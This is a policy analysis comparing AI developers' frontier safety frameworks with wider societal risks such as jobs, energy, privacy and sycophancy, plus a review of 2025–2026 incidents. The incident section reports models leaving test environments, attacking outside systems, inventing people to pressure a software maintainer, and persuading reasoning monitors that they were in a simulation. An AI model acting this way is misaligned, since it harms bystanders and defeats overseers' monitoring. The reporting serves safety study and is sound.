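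Anthropic's phrase about the balance of power concerns a different danger, that a sudden advance gives one state a dangerous advantage. Some safeguards in the frameworks could widen the research divide. If a company reserves its strongest biology model for trusted users, a laboratory in a country where the company knows few institutions may find it harder to qualify. Microsoft's published estimates of AI use by country range from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer economies. The estimates measure use rather than research, and Microsoft makes no commitment alongside them about where or how it will release a model.

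Market concentration may give a few companies too much power over prices and access. It can also let one flaw disrupt banks, hospitals and ministries at once if they all rely on the same model. In a footnote, Anthropic recommends that future oversight try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This would help competition a little, but it is advice to regulators and does not restrain Anthropic.

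An appendix to Anthropic's policy treats a dominant position almost as an advantage. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, because a company far ahead has time to wait. Someone worried about market concentration would see the lead itself as the problem, and the policy contains no measure to address it.

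No framework has a threshold for the failure of a widely used model. Service contracts may compensate individual customers for an outage, but they do little about the combined effect of hundreds of organisations losing the same system at once.

### Environment, privacy and copyright

Training and running models uses electricity, water for cooling and raw materials for chips, and the emissions depend on how utilities generate the power. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe counts ecological damage among the crises that AI development is making worse, and criticises plans to power new American data centres with fossil fuels.

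Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta address environmental effects in sustainability reports, which give company-wide emissions and set climate targets. These targets can influence where a company builds data centres and what power it buys, but they don't require it to delay any particular model. A company can also meet them by cutting emissions elsewhere while its AI systems use more electricity every year.

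Models can also expose personal information from their training data or from users' conversations, and they can help someone piece together private facts about another person. The frameworks may add to this risk, because a company that screens for weapons requests or suspicious accounts has to analyse what its users write. The added privacy risk is probably justified when screening for biological weapons, but none of the three current frameworks sets a limit on it.

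Privacy policies state which data a company collects and how long it keeps them. Regulators oversee these policies but not the economic programmes. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. That pressure came from the law rather than from a promise by the company.

Copyright is in a similar position. Developers train models on books, images and music, often without the owners' permission, and the models can produce work that competes with the originals. The EU's Code of Practice deals with copyright separately from safety and security. According to Bengio and colleagues, six of the twelve companies had signed the Code by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act, so a failure on copyright could affect what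 they offer in Europe, even though no safety framework covers copyright.

### Who can reduce a systemic risk

Companies protect their models with several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails another may still work. Bengio and colleagues write that such layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and "may play less of a role in managing systemic risks". A filter can refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe because the request itself is dangerous, but a request to summarise a contract is harmless, and the effect on junior lawyers' jobs comes from millions of such requests.

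For such risks, they put more weight on societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. For jobs, this could mean monitoring which skills are losing value, insuring people against unemployment, setting up training partnerships between government and business, and supporting education throughout working life. Governments, employers and schools would have to do most of this, though AI companies can help pay for it.

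However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well most resilience measures work for AI, and that studies of retraining have mixed results. Their table of example measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, but none for labour or autonomy. Funding is also modest. OpenAI's $50 million is about 0.15% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes the money is meant to support.

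Developers can still influence these risks. They set prices, decide when to release a model and to whom, design the product, and choose how much electricity to use and where. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. The essay's examples are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the argument applies equally to a product that replaces workers. The foreword to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report makes a similar admission: "In some areas, we have direct control over outcomes."

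The events of 2026 leave little doubt that companies can control the pace of AI development and release. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). OpenAI had held back training runs in August because of cyber risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model. Neither pause was meant to protect jobs, but companies can also delay a model for that reason, for example to protect call-centre workers. Bengio and colleagues list pacing deployment to give the workforce time to adapt among the measures researchers have proposed.

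Product design matters most for autonomy. If people leave an AI system's errors uncorrected because fixing them is a nuisance, the developer can make them easier to fix. Bengio and colleagues report that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract the mental shortcuts behind overreliance. Users may dislike this, since many turn to AI to save effort, and a company that slows them down may lose them to a competitor.

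The usual objection to proposals of this kind is competition. On catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Likewise, an employer that can't buy an agent from one company may buy it from another. But Anthropic's policy still covers catastrophic risks, and it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic could do the same for jobs, for example by promising to measure the effects of its own products and recommending slower deployment only if its competitors agreed.

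A more serious difficulty is that the harm and the benefit often come from the same use. Refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't hurt most users, but delaying a good translation tool hurts everyone who needs a translation. Bengio and colleagues add that it is often hard to predict whether a system will replace workers, help them or create new jobs.

Dobbe's work offers a way to divide the responsibility. Engineers in system safety, a discipline that grew out of managing hazards in complex technology, treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and laws. On this view, testing a model alone could not show that it is safe for the labour market. But the developer is also part of the system, so it should be responsible for the parts it controls.

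### What a commitment on jobs would have to measure

Testing a model before release is not enough, because benchmarks of work tasks give some idea of which occupations AI will affect but may not reliably predict employment or wages. A workable commitment would require the company to measure what happens to workers once their employers have the product, compare them with similar workers whose employers do not, and state how it would respond. Anthropic's test for its own researchers could be adapted as the trigger for that response. If a model could do most of the work in an occupation at a competitive cost, the company would have to release it in stages.

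Suppose a company has built an agent that answers customer calls (the figures here are invented). It sells the agent first to a randomly chosen group of the interested firms. The other firms, which employ 150,000 call-centre workers, have to wait six months. During that time, 6% of the workers in each group quit. The waiting firms replace everyone who quits, so their employment stays level. The firms with the agent replace nobody and dismiss another 2%, so their employment falls by 8%. Because the company chose the firms at random, it can be fairly confident that the agent caused the difference.

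The company could have promised in advance to expand sales only as fast as other call centres could hire the people dismissed. In the next six months, it could then sell the agent to firms employing up to 112,500 of the 150,000 workers. Those firms would dismiss 2% of their workers, or 2,250 people, and the remaining firms, with 37,500 workers, would have 2,250 vacancies from normal turnover of 6%. If the first trial had led firms to dismiss 6% instead of 2%, the limit would be firms with 75,000 workers, because dismissals and vacancies would then each come to 4,500.

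This rule has weaknesses. Some of the vacancies would otherwise have gone to people looking for a first job, so the rule protects current staff at the expense of newcomers, for whom the early evidence is most worrying. The company would also have to track hiring of junior workers. Firms with the agent might win business from those without it, which would distort the comparison. Once the last firms bought the agent, no others would be left to hire the people they dismissed, so the rule could slow job losses but not prevent them. It would still give workers and governments more time and better evidence.

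The company would also need staffing figures from its customers, which it could require as a condition of early access. Someone would have to decide when the limit applied, and an outsider would have to check the figures. These problems also arise with other risks. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability is that its danger must be measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A staged release would make the effect on jobs measurable, but only after some workers had been affected.

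Energy use is easier to measure because companies can meter it, but a company could keep a promise to improve efficiency while its total consumption rose. If a new model needs half as much electricity per task and customers give it three times as many tasks, total use rises by 50%. A useful commitment would therefore limit total consumption, including training, and account for where and when the company draws power, since the same data centre does more damage on a strained grid that burns coal than on one with spare wind power. If a launch would exceed the limit, the company could restrict free use or postpone the launch until new low-carbon supply was available.

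## Why companies and lawmakers limit the frameworks to a few risks

A company could include a staged release or a cap on electricity use in its framework, but none of the twelve companies is known to have done so. Several companies explain how they choose which risks to cover, and their criteria exclude most of the Report's risk categories. California and the European Union now set minimum lists of risks, which are also short.

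### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the most exact account. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: it is possible to trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
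- *Severe*: the threat could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

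Nuclear weapons do not meet all five criteria, and OpenAI lists them only as a Research Category. Few outcomes are more severe, but much of the expertise needed to build a bomb is classified, and OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. So a risk can be extremely severe and still have no threshold, partly because the company cannot test for it properly.

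AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria more easily. OpenAI tracks it as a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", while conceding that the harmful consequences could be hard to predict. OpenAI may well be right to track it, but if a path to harm as indirect as faster research is enough to meet the criteria, they leave a lot of room for judgement.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not repeat the five criteria. Its financial limit is $1 billion, at most a hundredth of the limit in version 2. OpenAI explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the newer one follows the law. The newer document also covers manipulation, although OpenAI had decided that persuasion did not fit version 2. The five criteria therefore still determine which risks get OpenAI's own thresholds, but no longer which risks it has to assess.

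### Biological weapons, ordinary errors and lost jobs

The table applies the criteria to three of the Report's risks. The verdicts on errors and jobs are inferences from OpenAI's wording, because its framework assesses neither.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Reliability failures | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | pass | pass | pass |
| Measurable | pass | fail | fail |
| Severe | pass | only if many small harms count together | probably pass |
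| Net new | pass | usually fail | arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | pass | depends on what counts as the outcome | fail |

Biological weapons fit the criteria very well. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a threat, from the first idea to release. It also tests whether the model can work with outside tools, for example to order materials online. The automated tests measure only proxies for the real ability, and experts may then check that ability more thoroughly. OpenAI thinks a new pathogen could kill millions, and nobody can undo the spread of a contagious disease.

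Most reliability failures are too small to count as severe, and most are not new, since people died of wrong doses long before chatbots existed. Failures in a very widely used model are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines a day and one answer in a million leads to a death (the figures are invented). That makes 10 deaths a day, or 3,650 a year. Version 2's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths, which don't have to happen in one event, so the total could qualify. OpenAI might also accept the scale as new.

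The chatbot would still fail on measurability. Its error rate is easy to measure, but the damage depends heavily on whether a pharmacist checks every dose, which can't be determined by testing the model alone. It is unclear whether the chatbot meets the last criterion, because each death is immediate and permanent, but the yearly total builds up slowly enough for the company to correct the model after the first few weeks.

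Job losses could meet the severity test through lost pay alone. If 5 million people each lost $50,000 in yearly pay, the total would be $250 billion. But employers and customers would gain some of what those workers lost, and OpenAI does not explain whether "economic damage" means gross or net losses. Automation is an old problem, though an AI system that did most office work cheaply would be new.

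Job losses most clearly fail the last criterion, because layoffs spread over months or years and governments can insure workers or pay for retraining. But under OpenAI's wording, such measures only have to be feasible, and they can remain so for decades without anyone paying for them. Job losses also fail the measurability criterion, because tests of work tasks are a poor guide to employment.

### How Meta and Microsoft choose

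Meta starts from outcomes, while OpenAI starts from capabilities. Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company first defines a catastrophic outcome, then works out scenarios that could lead to it and identifies the abilities a model would need to make a scenario possible. The threshold depends on whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one of those scenarios. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for outcomes it has missed, and promises to design new tests if any are found.

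Meta also sets aside outcomes that nobody can yet measure rigorously, though its approach sounds more open than OpenAI's. It investigates these outcomes without giving them full status, much as OpenAI does with its Research Categories. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly inspired its own criteria, which helps explain the similarity.

Meta's new framework, announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), adds loss of control to cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Eight of the twelve companies now cover loss of control. The earlier count of seven relied on METR's December 2025 comparison for Meta's entry. Meta also promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including how honest they should be, and to report how well each model follows it. This will give readers some information about everyday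 behaviour, although the framework's catastrophic thresholds do not depend on it.

In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Microsoft describes studying a range of risks linked to capabilities, assessing how severe and how likely each one is, and applying the framework to "the highest-priority risks". Microsoft sets no fixed minimum like OpenAI's thousands of deaths, so in principle a moderate harm that is almost certain could outrank a very unlikely catastrophe. Microsoft gives no weights for severity and likelihood, so an outsider cannot redo the ranking.

 

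Microsoft applies its Responsible AI Standard, a wider programme, to harms outside its frontier safety framework. In *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its submission under the OECD's reporting scheme, Microsoft describes its tracked capabilities as risks that "warrant additional governance steps". It kept a list of tracked capabilities when it revised the safety framework in February 2026. Meta similarly describes its framework as a complement to broader governance, and Google DeepMind writes that it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity".

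The companies also consult one another. OpenAI says it may use feedback from bodies including the Frontier Model Forum when deciding what to track. The November 2025 Key Update cites the same association for the frameworks' focus on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Shared advice probably helps companies agree on tests, but it also makes each of them less likely to add an unusual risk.

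### What the law adds

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which it defines by both the size of the harm and its cause. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

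- by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

| Heading in the Report's 2026 edition | Named in the EU Code | Within SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | no | only extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
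| Influence and manipulation | yes | no |
| Cyberattacks | yes | only attacks by an unsupervised model |
| Biological and chemical risks | yes | yes |
| Reliability challenges | no | no |
| Loss of control | yes | yes |
| Labour market impacts | no | no |
| Risks to human autonomy | no, apart from manipulation | no |

Neither set of rules names reliability, labour or the wider risks to autonomy, and fraud and fake sexual images are almost as neglected. Neither set includes the six headings that the Report dropped in 2026. The cyberattack part of California's definition is also narrower than it first appears. It would not cover a break-in in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because the criminal is supervising the model.

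The Code does allow for risks beyond the four it names. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, has a step for identifying risks before the company analyses them. Under the Code, signatories should use that step to look for other large-scale threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company could find a privacy or labour risk this way. OpenAI describes its own structured search for risks, and ended up with the same four that the Code names.

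*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed Illinois's SB 315 among "recent and pending state laws". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but does not specify which risks.

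Companies are helping to spread California's definition of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that new rules define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 and apply to developers above certain thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending. The same month, OpenAI proposed that federal law build on the state laws. A shared definition saves companies from writing a different framework for every state. It also means lawmakers are adopting a scope close to the one companies had already chosen.

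According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can check what they say. This is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but lawmakers will learn mostly about the risks in the law's definition. If a framework leaves out effects on jobs, for example, it will not give lawmakers the evidence that might justify including them.

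Companies sometimes go further than the law. Six frameworks cover automated AI research, which is not a separate category in the Code or SB 53. Singer and colleagues list the possibility of AI fully automating its own development among the problems California still has to address.

### The case for a short list

Companies need a way to test whether a model has reached a threshold. METR describes most thresholds as levels that companies compare with the results of model evaluations. If no evaluation can show that a model has reached a level, the company cannot tell when its promise applies, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had created its framework in 2023 as a guide to "identifying progress in capability" and planning a response. A framework built for that purpose is poorly suited to harms that depend mainly on how employers or hospitals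 use a model.

Companies also have limited attention. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that it can give the worst risks attention that matches their size. For example, if its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No company could do this for every minor error, such as a made-up footnote.

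Companies can also point out that other rules already apply to many of the omitted harms. Discrimination law applies to employers whether or not they use AI, and data protection authorities can act on privacy violations. This argument works well for harms that have a regulator and a body of case law, but it is much weaker for harms such as clinicians slowly losing a skill, because it is hard to name a law that anyone has broken.

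### Harms that add up slowly

The requirement for sudden or irremediable harm excludes slow harms entirely, however large they become. SB 53's reference to a single incident has the same effect. Under it, 6,000 deaths that occur one at a time would not count, although an accident that kills 60 people is large enough to. A legislator might accept this because a single disaster is easier to attribute to a model, but the strength of the evidence has no bearing on how much the victims matter.

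The argument that some risks are hard to measure is harder to dismiss, since a promise that can't be tested is nearly worthless. But this is a reason not to set a capability threshold, and a company can make other commitments. NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination without giving it a threshold, and OpenAI commits to developing better tests for the risks in its Research Categories. OpenAI could put emotional dependence or large-scale errors in a similar category without claiming to know what the threshold should be.

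### Who chooses the test

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates risk planning from risk identification, and places decisions about scope, objectives and criteria in the planning stage. Whoever makes those decisions limits which risks the later stages can find. OpenAI wrote its own criteria, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. Even when a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI says only that it "may decide" to monitor it.

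*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on version 2, objects to the removal of persuasion. It accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that OpenAI should still track the most extreme levels of persuasion, because a preparedness framework is meant to watch for risks long before they become problems. The argument is strong for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, since a public information campaign would be little defence against it. It is weaker for ordinary propaganda, where one company's threshold would change little.

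Readers may also mistake a framework for a full account of a model's risks, although the companies warn against this. Meta and Microsoft state that they govern other risks elsewhere, while OpenAI puts its statement about less severe harms in a footnote. But a hospital manager who hears that a model meets its safety framework's requirements could easily conclude that it is safe to use on a ward, even though the manager would learn almost nothing from the framework about how often the model gets a dose wrong.

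Dobbe's work on system safety helps explain why. Reliability is a property of a component and safety is a property of the whole system, so either can exist without the other. In Dobbe's example, AI weather forecasts in aviation can be wrong without causing an accident because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

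This is a serious problem for OpenAI's measurability criterion. If harm depends on the surrounding system, a rule that covers only risks a company can measure in the model will keep leaving out the same kinds of harm. But Dobbe's argument also counts against fixing this by adding an error-rate threshold to every framework, since an acceptable rate for a weather forecast might be disastrous for a prescription. It points towards commitments about particular uses, such as a ban on unsupervised prescribing. Dobbe adds that once developers can foresee a malfunction, they should not leave users to catch it.

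Dobbe also objects that the January 2025 edition of the Report does not examine how complete its list of risks is or how that list was negotiated. This objection applies to the whole comparison because, although the Report is broader than any company's framework, people chose its headings too, and a risk can be missing from both.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It also identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own assessment differs from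 a public one.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends a combination of measures, including targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and a set of digital rights with remedies. The duty to prevent harm would widen the scope most, because it would not depend on a list of risks and could apply to slow or ordinary harms. It would also be much vaguer than a threshold. A company can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it would need a regulator or court to clarify how much harm to people's jobs or judgement it had to prevent.

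OpenAI may change the scope of its framework before any British law does. It is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, OpenAI called for an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. They would strengthen protection against the risks the framework already covers, but they do not add everyday errors or risks to jobs and human autonomy.

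## Incidents and harms of 2025 and 2026 compared with the risks the frameworks cover

Whether the frameworks leave out too much depends partly on what has gone wrong. The table groups six cases from 2025 and 2026 under the Report's headings and lists any provision for each in the developer's framework at the time.

| Case | Heading in the Report | Framework at the time | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
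| Claude models entered outside systems during security tests, 2026 | Malfunction, between reliability and loss of control | Anthropic, version 3.4 when the company disclosed the cases | A threshold for misalignment, aimed at other harms |
| Attackers used Claude in a large hacking campaign, 2025 | Cyberattacks | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Risk under assessment, no threshold |
| Grok made sexual images of real people, January 2026 | AI-generated content and criminal activity | xAI, December 2025 | None |
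| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, April 2025 | Risks to human autonomy | OpenAI, version 2 | None |
| Fewer jobs for young workers in some occupations, 2022 to 2025 | Labour market impacts | All twelve | None |
| Three developers could not rule out help with biological weapons, 2025 | Biological and chemical risks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Thresholds, and safeguards added as a precaution |

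### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case of its own in an *Incident Report*.

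In the Anthropic and AISI tests, a model without the filters that normally block hacking had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to the instructions in Anthropic's tests, the model had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. AISI provided internet access on purpose because a human attacker would have it.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst in both sets of tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which the model published malicious software in a public code repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

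AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions against people or organisations outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but that rate applies to one difficult and sometimes misconfigured task.

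### Between an error and loss of control

These incidents were malfunctions, though it is less clear whether the models made a mistake or disregarded human limits. They required cyber skill, but they were not malicious use, because nobody meant to attack the outsiders. They were also not loss of control in the Report's strict sense, because people could still stop the models. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert.

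One way to test whether a model acted on a mistaken belief is to correct the belief and see whether the model stops. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like a reliability failure, though the model was also reckless. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

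*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at AISI. The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four such edits, the model, when asked, said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%).

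A model that attacks someone it has just identified as a real bystander can't be acting out of ignorance, so misalignment is a better explanation. Mythos 5 was not the only such model, as six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they would have called the attack harmful. However, the replays were simulations, so a model that suspects it is in a simulation is right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. They still recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are not.

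In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A classification of these incidents by cause would therefore have changed between July and September.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the cases as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident and AISI did so deliberately. He believes the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

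### What the test incidents changed

The incidents do not appear to have triggered any threshold at Anthropic. The company already assessed Mythos 5 under its threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings. It did raise its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" in August, partly because of the disclosures, according to a news report carried by Webull.

The threshold is aimed at different harms. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or undermining decisions in a major government. Breaking into a stranger's system to finish an exercise is not one of them. Mowshowitz argues that the analysis focuses too much on intentional harm, when much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental. Anthropic's framework therefore covers the probable cause of its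 incidents but not the harm they did.

An incident in January 2026, which Anthropic did not discover until August, happened under version 2.2 of its policy. A few months before the incident, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had explained that this version's commitments on misalignment applied to more capable future models. The policy had so far taken effect mainly against human misuse.

The effect on OpenAI was greater. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident when it slowed training in August, and it began to rewrite its framework, though it was still using version 2 in November. But the threshold it applied to Astra concerned the model's ability to hack, so a model with the same ability would have met it even if it had never left its test environment.

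Anthropic mostly changed its procedures. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused external security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It also built a classifier to stop models from leaving a test. It asked its testing partners to cut off the internet by default, check that each task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions. For example, partners would tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

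The framework includes none of this. Anthropic last revised it in July, before the disclosures. The company admitted that its earlier security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all". Frameworks mostly attach safeguards to a model's release or to its use inside the company, and those safeguards don't cover an outside test with the filters off. A developer could therefore have covered every risk in the Report and still had this gap.

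Several frameworks rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and the incidents also exposed a weakness in this safeguard. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read the reasoning after the fact would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about a simulation convinced the monitor too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on its public models would have blocked all three main incidents.

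Outside testing remains largely voluntary. Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), which was the first time the institute had been left out.

### Hacking and sexual images

Deliberate misuse is easier to classify. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic had disrupted what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

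The espionage campaign was the kind of risk the frameworks are meant to cover, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had no threshold for it and contributed little to the response. The company closed accounts and notified victims, as it would for any breach of its usage policy, and that may have been enough for this campaign.

Anthropic also looks for misuse that its framework leaves out. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has case studies of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence operations as well as hacking and biological misuse. The case studies show that these harms occur and that Anthropic acts on some of them, but not how many it misses.

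The clearest case of a harm the frameworks don't cover involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate altered photographs from images that Grok made from text alone, so the number of real victims is uncertain.

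xAI's framework had no provision for this. X restricted the image tool in January after a public outcry, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation.

A capability threshold would probably not have helped, because the danger came less from the model's abilities than from the product. Anyone on a large social network could make such an image by replying to a photograph, and everyone else could see the result. A rule requiring xAI to test new features for abuse before launch would have been more useful.

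### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. This behaviour is largely a risk to human autonomy under the Report's 2026 headings.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was ten days old when OpenAI released the update, and it had no category for sycophancy. OpenAI's own review, published in May 2025, found that the usual tests had looked good and that the company had not tested specifically for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it.

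OpenAI then promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even where it could not measure them precisely. This undercuts the argument that only measurable risks can affect a release. The promise does not specify how bad the behaviour must be, and OpenAI did not put it in the framework. But unlike the framework's thresholds, the promise would apply to a case like this one.

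It is much harder to establish how much harm such behaviour does. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. The company's figures on emotional attachment and signs of psychosis among users do not show how much harm the behaviour does either.

### Jobs for young workers

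The strongest sign of harm to employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones, such as nursing. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

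*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had made no significant difference to pay or hours in Denmark by 2024. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Both findings could be right, because a large loss in a small group can barely change the average. If workers under 26 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation (an invented figure) and lost 13% of those jobs, total employment would fall by about 1%. The studies also measure different things, since a survey of employed people provides little information about graduates who weren't hired.

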